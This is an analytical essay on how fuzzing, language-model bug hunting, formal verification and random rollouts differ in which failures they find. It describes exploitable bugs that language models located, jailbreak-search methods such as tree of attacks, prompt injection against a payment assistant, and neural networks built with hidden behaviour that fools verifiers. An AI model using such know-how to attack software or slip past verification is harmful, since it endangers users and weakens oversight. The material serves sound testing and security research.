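The fuzzers' bugs affected real programs at least as much as the users' bugs did, though none of them did much harm. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that users of a mature compiler have already run into the bugs that affect common code. If so, the remaining bugs are rare cases with a tiny failure rate, whichever method finds them. In a younger compiler, the users' bugs might well matter more. The packages' tests could also have missed failures, since in a sample they ran a median of 47% of the code's statements. An attacker could raise a known compiler bug's failure rate by writing code to exploit it.

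### Language models as bug finders

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten language models search for bugs in 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025. The researchers compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of those bugs.

Most of the models' findings that matched no maintainer's fix were also real bugs. A panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of them, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. At the current rate of fixes, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs the models found would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

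The models were more likely to find errors that are visible in a few lines of code. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of their findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that failed to handle a kind of input it should have handled made up 7.7% of the models' findings and 18.0% of the fixes. AutoTest had a similar weakness. Missing cases made up a quarter of EiffelBase users' reports but only 2% of the faults AutoTest found. The maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or that someone has to notice in the output. Paina and colleagues think this is because people often discover bugs by using the software, while the models mainly read its code.

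The maintainers' list combines users' complaints, the maintainers' own discoveries and their views about what is worth fixing. Some of the gap may therefore come from different priorities rather than different search methods. The list also has errors. The researchers checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12.

### Would longer tests find the same faults?

Two methods that would eventually find the same faults can find quite different ones if both stop early. AutoTest ran for only half an hour on each class that users had complained about, and Ciupa and colleagues accept that longer runs might have given different results.

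Even runs of the same method can find different faults. Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues, in *On the Predictability of Random Tests for Object-Oriented Software*, tested 27 EiffelBase classes 30 times each, for 90 minutes at a time, changing only the random seed. Within ten minutes, a typical run had found 30% of the faults known from all 30 runs, and by the end it had found 38%. The number of faults varied little between runs, but the faults themselves differed. Ciupa, Pretschner and colleagues (2011), in *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing*, combined these results with the earlier comparison and concluded that counting faults is too coarse a way to compare methods.

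Chance therefore explains part of the small overlap between AutoTest and the users. AutoTest found four of the users' 25 faults. Going by those percentages, it would have found eight or nine if those faults had been as easy for it as the ones it usually finds. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different classes and session lengths.

Longer runs also bring diminishing returns. In *The Search for the Laws of Automatic Random Testing*, Furia, Meyer and colleagues (2012) ran an average of about two million tests per session on 42 Eiffel classes. The number of faults found grew roughly as a cubic polynomial in the logarithm of the number of tests. For Java classes, curves that level off often fit better. More time would slowly uncover faults missed because the right input was never tried, but it would not uncover the 62 faults that the original EiffelBase contracts could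 not reveal.

The language models provide a more direct test, because Paina and colleagues ran one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times with the same settings. A run recovered another run's findings at a median of 6.3 times the rate at which it recovered the maintainers' bugs, even within a single type of bug. If short budgets were the only problem, the two rates should be about equal. Raising Luna's reasoning effort increased the cost from $8 to $131 and the share of maintainers' bugs it found from 5.3% to 17.3%. But the share of its findings that matched a maintainer's fix stayed at about 7%, so the extra reasoning produced more findings of much the same kind.

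Switching models may not help much either. Other models found a maintainer's bug 87% of the time when all nine Luna runs found it, but only 5% of the time when none did. Adding a second model is therefore more like repeating one method than combining two.

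## What does fuzzing leave behind?

Google has given its fuzzers far more time than AutoTest had, running them continuously since December 2016 on more than 25,000 machines. By 2020, they had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020). *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues) examined 23,907 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, and concluded that the service often catches bugs quickly and that developers often patch them quickly. Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that projects enrolled for years can still contain serious vulnerabilities. Heavily fuzzed code is therefore a good place to look for the failures that remain after developers have fixed most of what a search method can find.

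### How a fuzzer chooses its tests

To fuzz the payment assistant's email parser, a programmer writes a small program, called a harness, that passes a string of bytes to the parser, and supplies a few valid emails as seeds. The fuzzer mutates the seeds, keeps any input that reaches a new branch of the code for further mutation, and usually discards the rest. The compiler also inserts checking code, called a sanitizer, that stops the program if it touches memory it shouldn't.

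Each part of this loop makes some failures easier to find than others. The sanitizer catches memory errors, but if an assistant reads €1,500 as €1.50, the result is still a valid number and nothing crashes, however many German invoices the fuzzer generates. A programmer can narrow this oracle gap by adding assertions or by comparing two programs that should give the same answer. Google (2017) cites an arithmetic bug in OpenSSL, a cryptography library, as evidence that fuzzing can find wrong answers as well as memory errors.

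Coverage helps a fuzzer get past some conditions but not others. Suppose a bug lies behind a check for a particular four-byte code. A random guess at all four bytes is right once in 256⁴ tries, or about 4.3 billion. If the parser compares one byte at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch and the fuzzer keeps the input. It then needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries on average, provided it mutates the right byte each time. If the parser compares all four bytes in a single step, a guess with three correct bytes produces the same coverage as one with none. Coverage also gives no guidance when a bug depends on how large a number is rather than on which branch runs.

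Relying on coverage can also make a fuzzer throw away useful inputs. Ormandy (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, gives the example of a program with two commands. The first runs all the code that the second runs and a little more, so a fuzzer trimming its pool would keep only the first. But the first always passes a safe length to the shared code, while the second passes whatever length the user typed, so only the second can trigger the bug in that code.

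Fuzzing can only find failures that the harness can trigger. If the harness cuts inputs off at a certain size, or never calls the code that handles attachments, fuzzing will never find failures that require larger inputs or that code, even with more machines.

### The cost of the next bug

When the detection rate is above zero, extra machines do help, but with diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs for more than four CPU-years in total. They found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time, so 512 machines would need less than a minute to repeat what one machine did in almost six hours. But finding each additional new bug within a fixed time took exponentially more machines.

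The formula they use to explain this is close to the one for the expected failure rate after testing, except that it counts bugs without weighting them by how often users meet them. If dᵢ is the detection rate of bug i, the expected number of bugs found after n tests is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − dᵢ)ⁿ].

If a program's bugs have detection rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a few tests find the easy ones. After that, each doubling of the number of tests finds about one more bug, because each bug is half as easy to hit as the one before. Real programs needn't follow this pattern, and a coverage-guided fuzzer's detection rates change as its pool grows. In a three-month run on the XML library libxml2, for example, coverage rose unexpectedly after a slow period. Overall, though, exponential growth in the computing effort needed fitted the data closely. It was probably an underestimate, because Böhme and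 Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the times in their records, which assumes that machines can share their discoveries without any overhead.

The maintainers of many OSS-Fuzz projects had supplied such thorough seeds that the fuzzer stopped finding new behaviour soon after it started. Böhme and Falk had to remove the seeds to have anything to measure.

They also estimate how many bugs an attacker could find after a defender has fixed the ones its own fuzzing found. Suppose Google finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs using 2.5 million. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month. The estimate covers only attackers who run the same fuzzer with the same setup.

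### A signature that nobody tested

In 2021 Ormandy found a bug in NSS, Mozilla's cryptography library. When NSS verified a digital signature, it copied the signature into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit, so an oversized signature overwrote the memory that followed. The code dated from 2003 and had been exploitable since 2012. Both Mozilla and OSS-Fuzz fuzzed NSS, and the Chrome team had run its own fuzzers on it until 2015. A commercial static analyser had monitored it since at least 2008. Ormandy calls the bug a textbook overflow that an ordinary sanitizer would easily detect, so the fuzzers must never have run an input that triggered it.

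Ormandy traced this to the harnesses, which tested each component of NSS separately. One fuzzer generated the kind of data that certificates contain and checked that NSS could decode it, but never used the result to verify a signature. Another reached code for verifying certificates, but it always supplied the same certificates and varied only the messages around them. OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the fuzzers, so the vulnerable code appeared well tested even though no single fuzzer could both create an oversized signature and have NSS check it.

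Ormandy also criticises a 10,000-byte limit on the fuzzers' inputs. The limit probably mattered less for this bug, since a few kilobytes were enough to trigger it, but it would stop the fuzzers from finding any bug that needs a larger certificate.

The fuzzer that found the bug was experimental. It recorded the chain of routines that led to each piece of code, and it extracted interesting parts of certificates and recombined them. Ormandy doubts that either idea was necessary and thinks even rudimentary fuzzing could have found the bug earlier. He mostly suggests changing the setup by allowing larger inputs, using the decoded objects before discarding them, and reporting coverage separately for each fuzzer. People had mistaken a limit of their harnesses for evidence that the code was safe.

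### What language models found in fuzzed code

A better harness doesn't always solve the problem. In 2024 Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and DeepMind, gave an agent running on the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related unfixed bugs. The agent found a routine that was meant to take a column number but could receive −1, a special marker, and would then write to the wrong part of memory. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

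Google Project Zero (2024) then investigated why fuzzers had missed the bug. One existing harness left out the extension containing the faulty routine, and another used an older version without the bug. The team checked that the seeds included the necessary keywords, then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on a version of the program that contained the bug. AFL didn't find it in 150 CPU-hours, although a single short database query can trigger it. The fuzzer could find the bug quickly only if it started from a seed very close to a triggering query. Coverage seemed to be a poor guide, perhaps because the bug depends on an unusual value in code that ordinary queries also reach.

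AFL is badly suited to database queries because most random changes to a query make it invalid. At the time, the Big Sleep team thought a fuzzer built for SQLite would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as their agent.

In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's tests of a new language model. The researchers gave the model a project's source code and a way to run the program, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a bug might be and ran experiments to check. It found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times.

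FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mark parts that belong to none. Real frames have only a few slices, but in a frame with 65,536, one slice has the same number as the marker. FFmpeg then treats a part of the picture that doesn't exist as belonging to that slice and writes outside the memory it should use. A fuzzer that starts with ordinary videos would have to add tens of thousands of slices to build such a frame, and code coverage gives it little guidance because a frame with 60,000 slices runs much the same code as one with 600. Someone reading the code who notices that the marker is also a possible slice number can work out the failing input directly.

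The model also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Triggering it required one number to be both below one limit and above a higher one. This is normally impossible, but the comparison gave the wrong answer for numbers far enough apart. The search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

Carlini and colleagues also ran their models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, a broader test than these examples, which could be lucky finds. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, produced about 250 to 275 crashes in those two categories and only one crash in a more serious category.

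Both laboratories' results show that more than a few memory errors remained in these projects after fuzzers had gone a long time without finding any. They don't prove that language models find more bugs than fuzzers do, because the fuzzers searched first and developers fixed what they found. Any different method will look good on code where the first method's easy finds have already been fixed, and a fuzzer might look equally impressive on code that only language models had checked. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget on code that neither had searched.

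Many of the model's searches also used the same oracle as a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them almost perfectly. All 112 bugs they had reported in Firefox after an earlier search with Opus 4.6 were real. But this oracle would still not flag the misread invoice. When Paina and colleagues used AI judges as the oracle instead of crashes, their models reported many arithmetic errors.

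### Coverage in neural networks

Code coverage does little to distinguish a neural network's inputs, so *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit in the network that produces a number, and it counts as covered if at least one test pushes that number above a chosen threshold. For a set of neurons N, a set of tests T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons in N that exceed t on at least one test in T) / (number of neurons in N).

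In three networks that classify handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. Activating the rest seemed a natural way to look for failures. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied the full coverage-guided fuzzing loop to neural networks.

Activating a neuron is only weakly analogous to running a line of code. A test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs, but a network can give a wrong answer through an unusual combination of neurons even if earlier tests activated each of them separately. Activating a neuron for the first time may also be harmless.

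In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage exposes more failures. They modified two standard attacks, which make small changes to an image so that a network misreads it, to also raise neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that recognised digits or photographs or chose steering angles. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, while 33 showed a negative one. Tests with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images. The researchers stress that these are correlations. They claim that neuron coverage is a poor target for generating tests, not that it is useless.

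Coverage was no better as a guide to retraining. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on tests from a coverage-guided fuzzer. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the models' quality didn't rise with coverage, and the fuzzer was less effective than an attack that used the network's gradients to calculate which small changes to an input would most increase the error.

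### Fuzzing agents and retraining them

Reinforcement-learning agents take a series of actions, and an early mistake often does no harm because the agent recovers. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) therefore looks for crashes, such as a car hitting a fence or a walking robot falling over. It mutates only the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars, and then lets the agent act. It keeps a starting situation for further mutation if the agent earned less reward than before, or if the sequence of events was unlike any it had already recorded. In 12 hours it found more than 80 crashes in each of five systems.

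Pang and colleagues then retrained one of the systems, a set of networks that tells aircraft how to avoid each other. They labelled the crashes by hand with the actions that would have prevented them, and mixed in an equal amount of data from random runs. Another 12 hours of fuzzing found 29 crashes, down from 139. On 3,000 random starting situations, the average reward barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

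This result shows that training removed many of the crashes MDPFuzz could find, but not what happened to other crashes, because the same fuzzer was used both times. The 3,000 random situations don't show that either, since Pang and colleagues chose ones that hadn't led to crashes. They used those situations to test whether training had made ordinary flying worse.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in MDPFuzz's code. In one task, for example, the fuzzer stored the situation at the end of a run instead of the start. After they fixed the code, a simpler version that ignored novelty and kept only situations with lower reward found more crashes than MDPFuzz in three of the four tasks they reran. They then rewrote both fuzzers and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many crashes as MDPFuzz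 on every task, and 175% more on the aircraft task.

Both fuzzers found more crashes than random testing in six of the seven tasks and tied with it in the seventh. In two tasks, however, random testing seemed to find a wider spread of crashes, while the fuzzers concentrated on a few clusters. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional plots of data with up to 406 dimensions. The clustering fits how the fuzzers work, since they keep mutating whatever has already lowered the reward.

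Tree of attacks with pruning uses much the same loop on language models, with a judge model's score instead of the reward. The attacks it finds may cluster for the same reason, as those of OpenAI's GPT-Red attacker did against a single defender.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran the cross-method test that Pang and colleagues had left out. They compared five fuzzers and random testing on three agents, which controlled a two-legged robot, an underpowered car climbing a hill and a simulated car in city traffic. MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but SeqDivFuzz found more varied ones because it stops a test early if the run looks too much like previous runs.

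Kang and colleagues set aside 1,000 random starting situations for each task to test the retrained agents. The original agents crashed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random situations, depending on the task, so this set could show whether training on a fuzzer's crashes also removed failures that random testing finds. Retraining on most fuzzers' crashes made the agents more robust, and the largest gains came from fuzzers designed to find varied crashes. Choosing the fuzzer that finds the most crashes could therefore leave a developer with a less robust agent than choosing one that finds more varied crashes.

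Some random starting situations are impossible to survive, so Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, separately trained agent completed the task from the same start. This rule excludes unfair tests, but it also makes the comparison miss crashes caused by weaknesses that both agents share.

Kang and colleagues also used the fuzzers' crashes to train monitors to recognise when an agent was heading for a crash. The monitors were typically more than 95% accurate, even on crashes from a fuzzer they hadn't been trained on. Crashes from different fuzzers evidently share features that a monitor can learn.

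## What do formal verifiers leave behind?

Fuzzers ran FFmpeg for years without building the one kind of video frame that broke it. A formal verifier's proof covers every input in the stated set, so the verifier doesn't have to build each one. Any failures that remain involve inputs outside that set, behaviour outside the property being proved, or differences between the program the verifier analysed and the one people run.

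### How a verifier covers every input

Suppose the email assistant uses a tiny neural network to decide how much of a bill it may pay without asking the user. The input x is the bill and the output y is the payment, both in thousands of euros. The network has two neurons that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 1), y = h₁ − h₂.

The developer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5 for every bill from 0 to 2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes the whole range through the network one step at a time. If x is between 0 and 2, then h₁ is between 0 and 2, and h₂ is between 0 and 1. The largest y these ranges allow is 2 − 0 = 2, which is above 1.5, so the proof fails.

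No bill actually produces a payment of 2. That would require x to be 2 in the first neuron and at most 1 in the second, but both neurons read the same x, which the intervals don't capture. The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the range of x and bounding each piece separately.

| Bill x | h₁ | h₂ | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
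| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The upper bound on y is at most 1.5 in every piece, so the three pieces together prove the property. The verifier could also split by whether each neuron is active. When x is above 1, both neurons are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. When x is below 1, only the first is active and y = x, so the true maximum is 1. Splitting this way gives exact answers, but n neurons that could each be active or inactive can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

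Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or returns a counterexample. An incomplete one may return "unknown", as happened with the intervals at first, but it can handle larger networks. The best current tools combine the two by computing quick bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

In the earlier model, a complete verifier that runs to completion finds every failure region inside its specification and none outside it. No other search method has such an extreme coverage bias.

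### Where bugs survive in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a fuzzer that writes random but valid C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since a disagreement means at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs in three years.

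Six of the bugs made CompCert silently produce wrong code. All six were in its front end, which processes the source code before the proven part begins. Two more came from the proof's description of the processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so neither caused silent errors.

Csmith mainly targets a compiler's middle section, which optimises code. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert after about six CPU-years of testing. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and Csmith found no wrong-code errors in the new version.

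Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three formally verified research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs, reading the code and fuzzing the network and file system, and found 16. None was in the protocols, the difficult rules by which the computers agree. They counted 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users.

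Eleven of the 16 bugs involved the thin layer connecting the proven code to the network, disk and memory. One system deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. Another bug was a stack overflow in code generated from the proven part, because the proof didn't cover the code's memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one system, IronFleet, so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and the verifier still accepted the changed code. In a payment system, the same omission could let a customer pay twice. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never included a guarantee against duplicates.

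The other three bugs were in the proof tools. When IronFleet's prover crashed, a script misread the output and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false.

More recent software shows the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The 105 million runs found no memory errors in the application code, but they did find a buffer overflow in the runtime software that Lean programs depend on, and a way to make the program stop working, which the specification hadn't ruled out.

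| Software | Proven code | Specification | Proof tools | Surrounding code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems | 0 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| zlib in Lean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The table leaves out a handful of CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues don't trace to a particular part. It counts the stack overflow as a bug in the surrounding code, as Fonseca and colleagues do.

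Proof tools can still accept invalid proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Verification still provides a second line of defence. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a proven property only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the verifier hides that mistake. Their testing kit, which targets the unproven parts, detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A verifier and a fuzzer therefore make a good pair in Littlewood and colleagues' sense, since each is strong where the other is weak.

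### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on seven tools that tried to prove or refute properties of many networks within time limits. The table shows the sizes of some of these networks, which the tools did not necessarily verify.

| Network | Weights | Inputs that can vary |
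|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Transformers that classify small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image generator has 68 million weights but only five varying inputs, so a verifier has a small space to split. Difficulty also depends on the property being checked. For the photographs, the property is usually that no barely visible change to one particular picture can alter the network's answer, and networks with a few million weights are now routine test cases for it. In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493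 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two that classified small photographs had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. Language models, with billions of weights, are at least ten thousand times larger.

### Training with a verifier in the loop

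When a verifier finds a counterexample, the developer can use it to repair the network. The procedure is called counterexample-guided repair:

1. Run the verifier. If it proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, add the counterexample to a list.
3. Adjust the weights so that the network behaves correctly on every listed input, while staying as good as possible at its normal task.
4. Go back to step 1.

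Step 3 is a constrained optimisation problem. If θ stands for the weights, J(θ) measures how badly the network does its normal task, and f(θ, x) is negative whenever the network violates the property on input x, the problem is to

minimise J(θ) subject to f(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every listed counterexample xᵢ.

Training with a formal verifier ends with a proof that also covers inputs that were never on the list, whereas ordinary adversarial training ends when the developer runs out of time or the search stops finding failures. Pang and colleagues' fuzzer found fewer crashes in the aircraft controller after they retrained it, but they had no way to show that none were left.

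However, the loop might never end. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a simple example where whether it ends depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns. A model computes θ − x, and its output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. Training should find the θ closest to zero that meets this requirement, which is θ = 1. A verifier that always returns the worst violation gives x = 1, and the next repair sets θ to 1. But a verifier that returns any violation might give x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to cover the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2.

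Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop always ends for some simple models, including linear regression, if the verifier returns the worst violation and the specification is linear. It ends because the worst violation is then at a corner of the input set, and there are finitely many corners. They also found a neural network for which the loop may run forever when the input set is unbounded. For ordinary networks with bounded input sets, they could not determine whether the loop always ends.

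They then compared sources of counterexamples in practice. An "optimal" verifier searched for the worst violation, while an "early-exit" verifier stopped at the first one it found. In 50 repairs of a digit classifier and 34 of aircraft controllers, the optimal verifier often needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit verifier usually finished sooner because each search was much quicker. On smaller networks, the two rarely differed by more than 30 seconds.

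For the digit classifier, Boetius and colleagues first searched with a gradient-based attack, which can find violations but can't prove that there are none. The attack was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and sometimes found more severe violations. They ran the verifier only after the attack stopped finding violations, which made the whole repair much faster.

When a repair succeeds, the proof rules out all failures of the stated kind, whichever search method was used. The search method affects how long the repair takes, and two networks repaired with different counterexamples may behave differently on inputs the specification doesn't cover.

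### Training for an easier proof

For each training example, certified training penalises the worst output that the verifier's bounds allow over a set of nearby inputs. If that output is acceptable, the network is provably safe for the whole set. Adversarial training instead penalises the worst output an attack has found, so the network may learn only to defeat a weak attack.

The payment network shows why this can reduce accuracy. Its interval bound was 2 and the limit was 1.5. Training could lower the bound to 1.5 by changing the first neuron to h₁ = ReLU(0.75x), and even the crudest verifier could then prove the property without splitting. But the assistant would pay only €750 of a €1,000 bill without asking, and €500 of a €2,000 bill. The original network was already safe and would have paid €1,000 in both cases.

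This loss is avoidable here because the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) produces the same payments as the original, and its interval bounds are exactly 0 and 1. In a large network, training may not find such an arrangement.

Real networks suited to formal verification also tend to be less accurate. The two small transformers that classified photographs in the competition correctly classified 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories. Both were trained mostly on adversarial examples, and one was also trained partly on certified bounds. Large networks trained only for accuracy get more than 95% right. Some of the gap is due to the transformers' small size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of certification on accuracy.

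Provable robustness is also much easier to achieve on simple tasks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) trained small networks on adversarial examples, with an added term to make verification faster. The networks were provably robust on 94.63% of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the figure was only 44.73%, even though each pixel could change by less than a hundredth of its range.

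### Changes the proof doesn't cover

Most image proofs limit how much each pixel may change. For example, a unit of brightness might run from black at 0 to white at 1, with a limit of 0.1 per pixel. In a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 moves the picture a straight-line distance of √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, and the proof covers this. Turning one black pixel white moves the picture a distance of only 1, but the proof doesn't cover this change because it exceeds the limit for that pixel.

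Training against one kind of change may not help with another. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained image classifiers with 32 attacks of five types. Training against one type did not always make a network robust to another, and sometimes made it weaker against the other type (s above 1 in the earlier model). In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks against several types together. None was as robust to each type as a network trained on that type alone, and the researchers proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting.

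These experiments used attacks, but proofs have the same limitation by definition, and each new kind of change needs its own specification and proof. Researchers have since written specifications for more kinds of change, including two in the 2025 competition. One covers small camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre, by giving each pixel lower and upper limits based on the values it takes during the movement. The other covers slanted handwriting. A second neural network generates the slanted digits, so the proof applies only to distortions that this network can produce.

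### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after each step. In single-precision arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the result can change between runs.

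Jia and Rinard exploited such errors to contradict a complete verifier. They took images that the verifier had certified and dimmed them until it could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer, and added random changes of less than a millionth of the brightness range. They tested 64 images with five ways of running the network, and in 82 of these 320 cases they found a permitted change that altered the answer, which the verifier had proved impossible.

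The researchers chose images at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary proofs fail. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, produced no false proofs for the dimmed digits. Its looser bounds left a margin, so it did not certify them. The researchers could get a false proof from CROWN too, but only by designing a special network.

The problem remains unsolved. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer uses a particular numerical precision or order of operations. Every verifier they tested missed it. The attack requires a malicious developer, but it could deceive a company that relies on a verifier to vet networks from outsiders.

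Rounding also affected the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers scored the results twice, first strictly and then accepting counterexamples within a millionth of a violation. Under the looser scoring, wrong answers or missing counterexamples rose from 5 to 17 for the runner-up, NeuralSAT, while α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring. One remedy is to restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced numbers, so that the verifier and the deployed network compute exactly the same thing. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

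### What can developers specify for a language model?

The sentence classifiers in the competition are among the few verification problems that involve language. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with typos, changed words or new phrasing, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing all the variants. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box.

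Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's phrasing may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that converts sentences into numbers, which is far larger than the classifier. Verified classifiers might still be useful for filtering a larger system's inputs, as their designers suggest.

Apart from its size, the language model itself is hard to verify mainly because nobody can write down the set of harmful replies, or the set of emails that contain a prompt injection, in a form a verifier can use. The payment code around the model is easier to specify. If this code were proven to send money only to payees the user has approved, an injection could not make it pay a stranger, even with a trick no red team had found. The assistant could still pay €1.50 on a €1,500 invoice from an approved payee.

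## What do random rollouts leave behind?

A proof about approved payees doesn't remove the misread-invoice failure, but random rollouts would probably find it because German users encounter it so often. The failures that rollouts miss are mostly ones users rarely encounter, but they can still do a lot of harm if the system has hundreds of millions of users or if an attacker learns how to cause them.

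### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the email assistant handles n randomly sampled emails without a failure. If its failure rate is q, the chance of this clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the q at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.0003. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Both bounds assume that the runs represent real use and that the oracle would have caught every failure.

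A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 9.5% chance of appearing in 100,000 rollouts, but it happens about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

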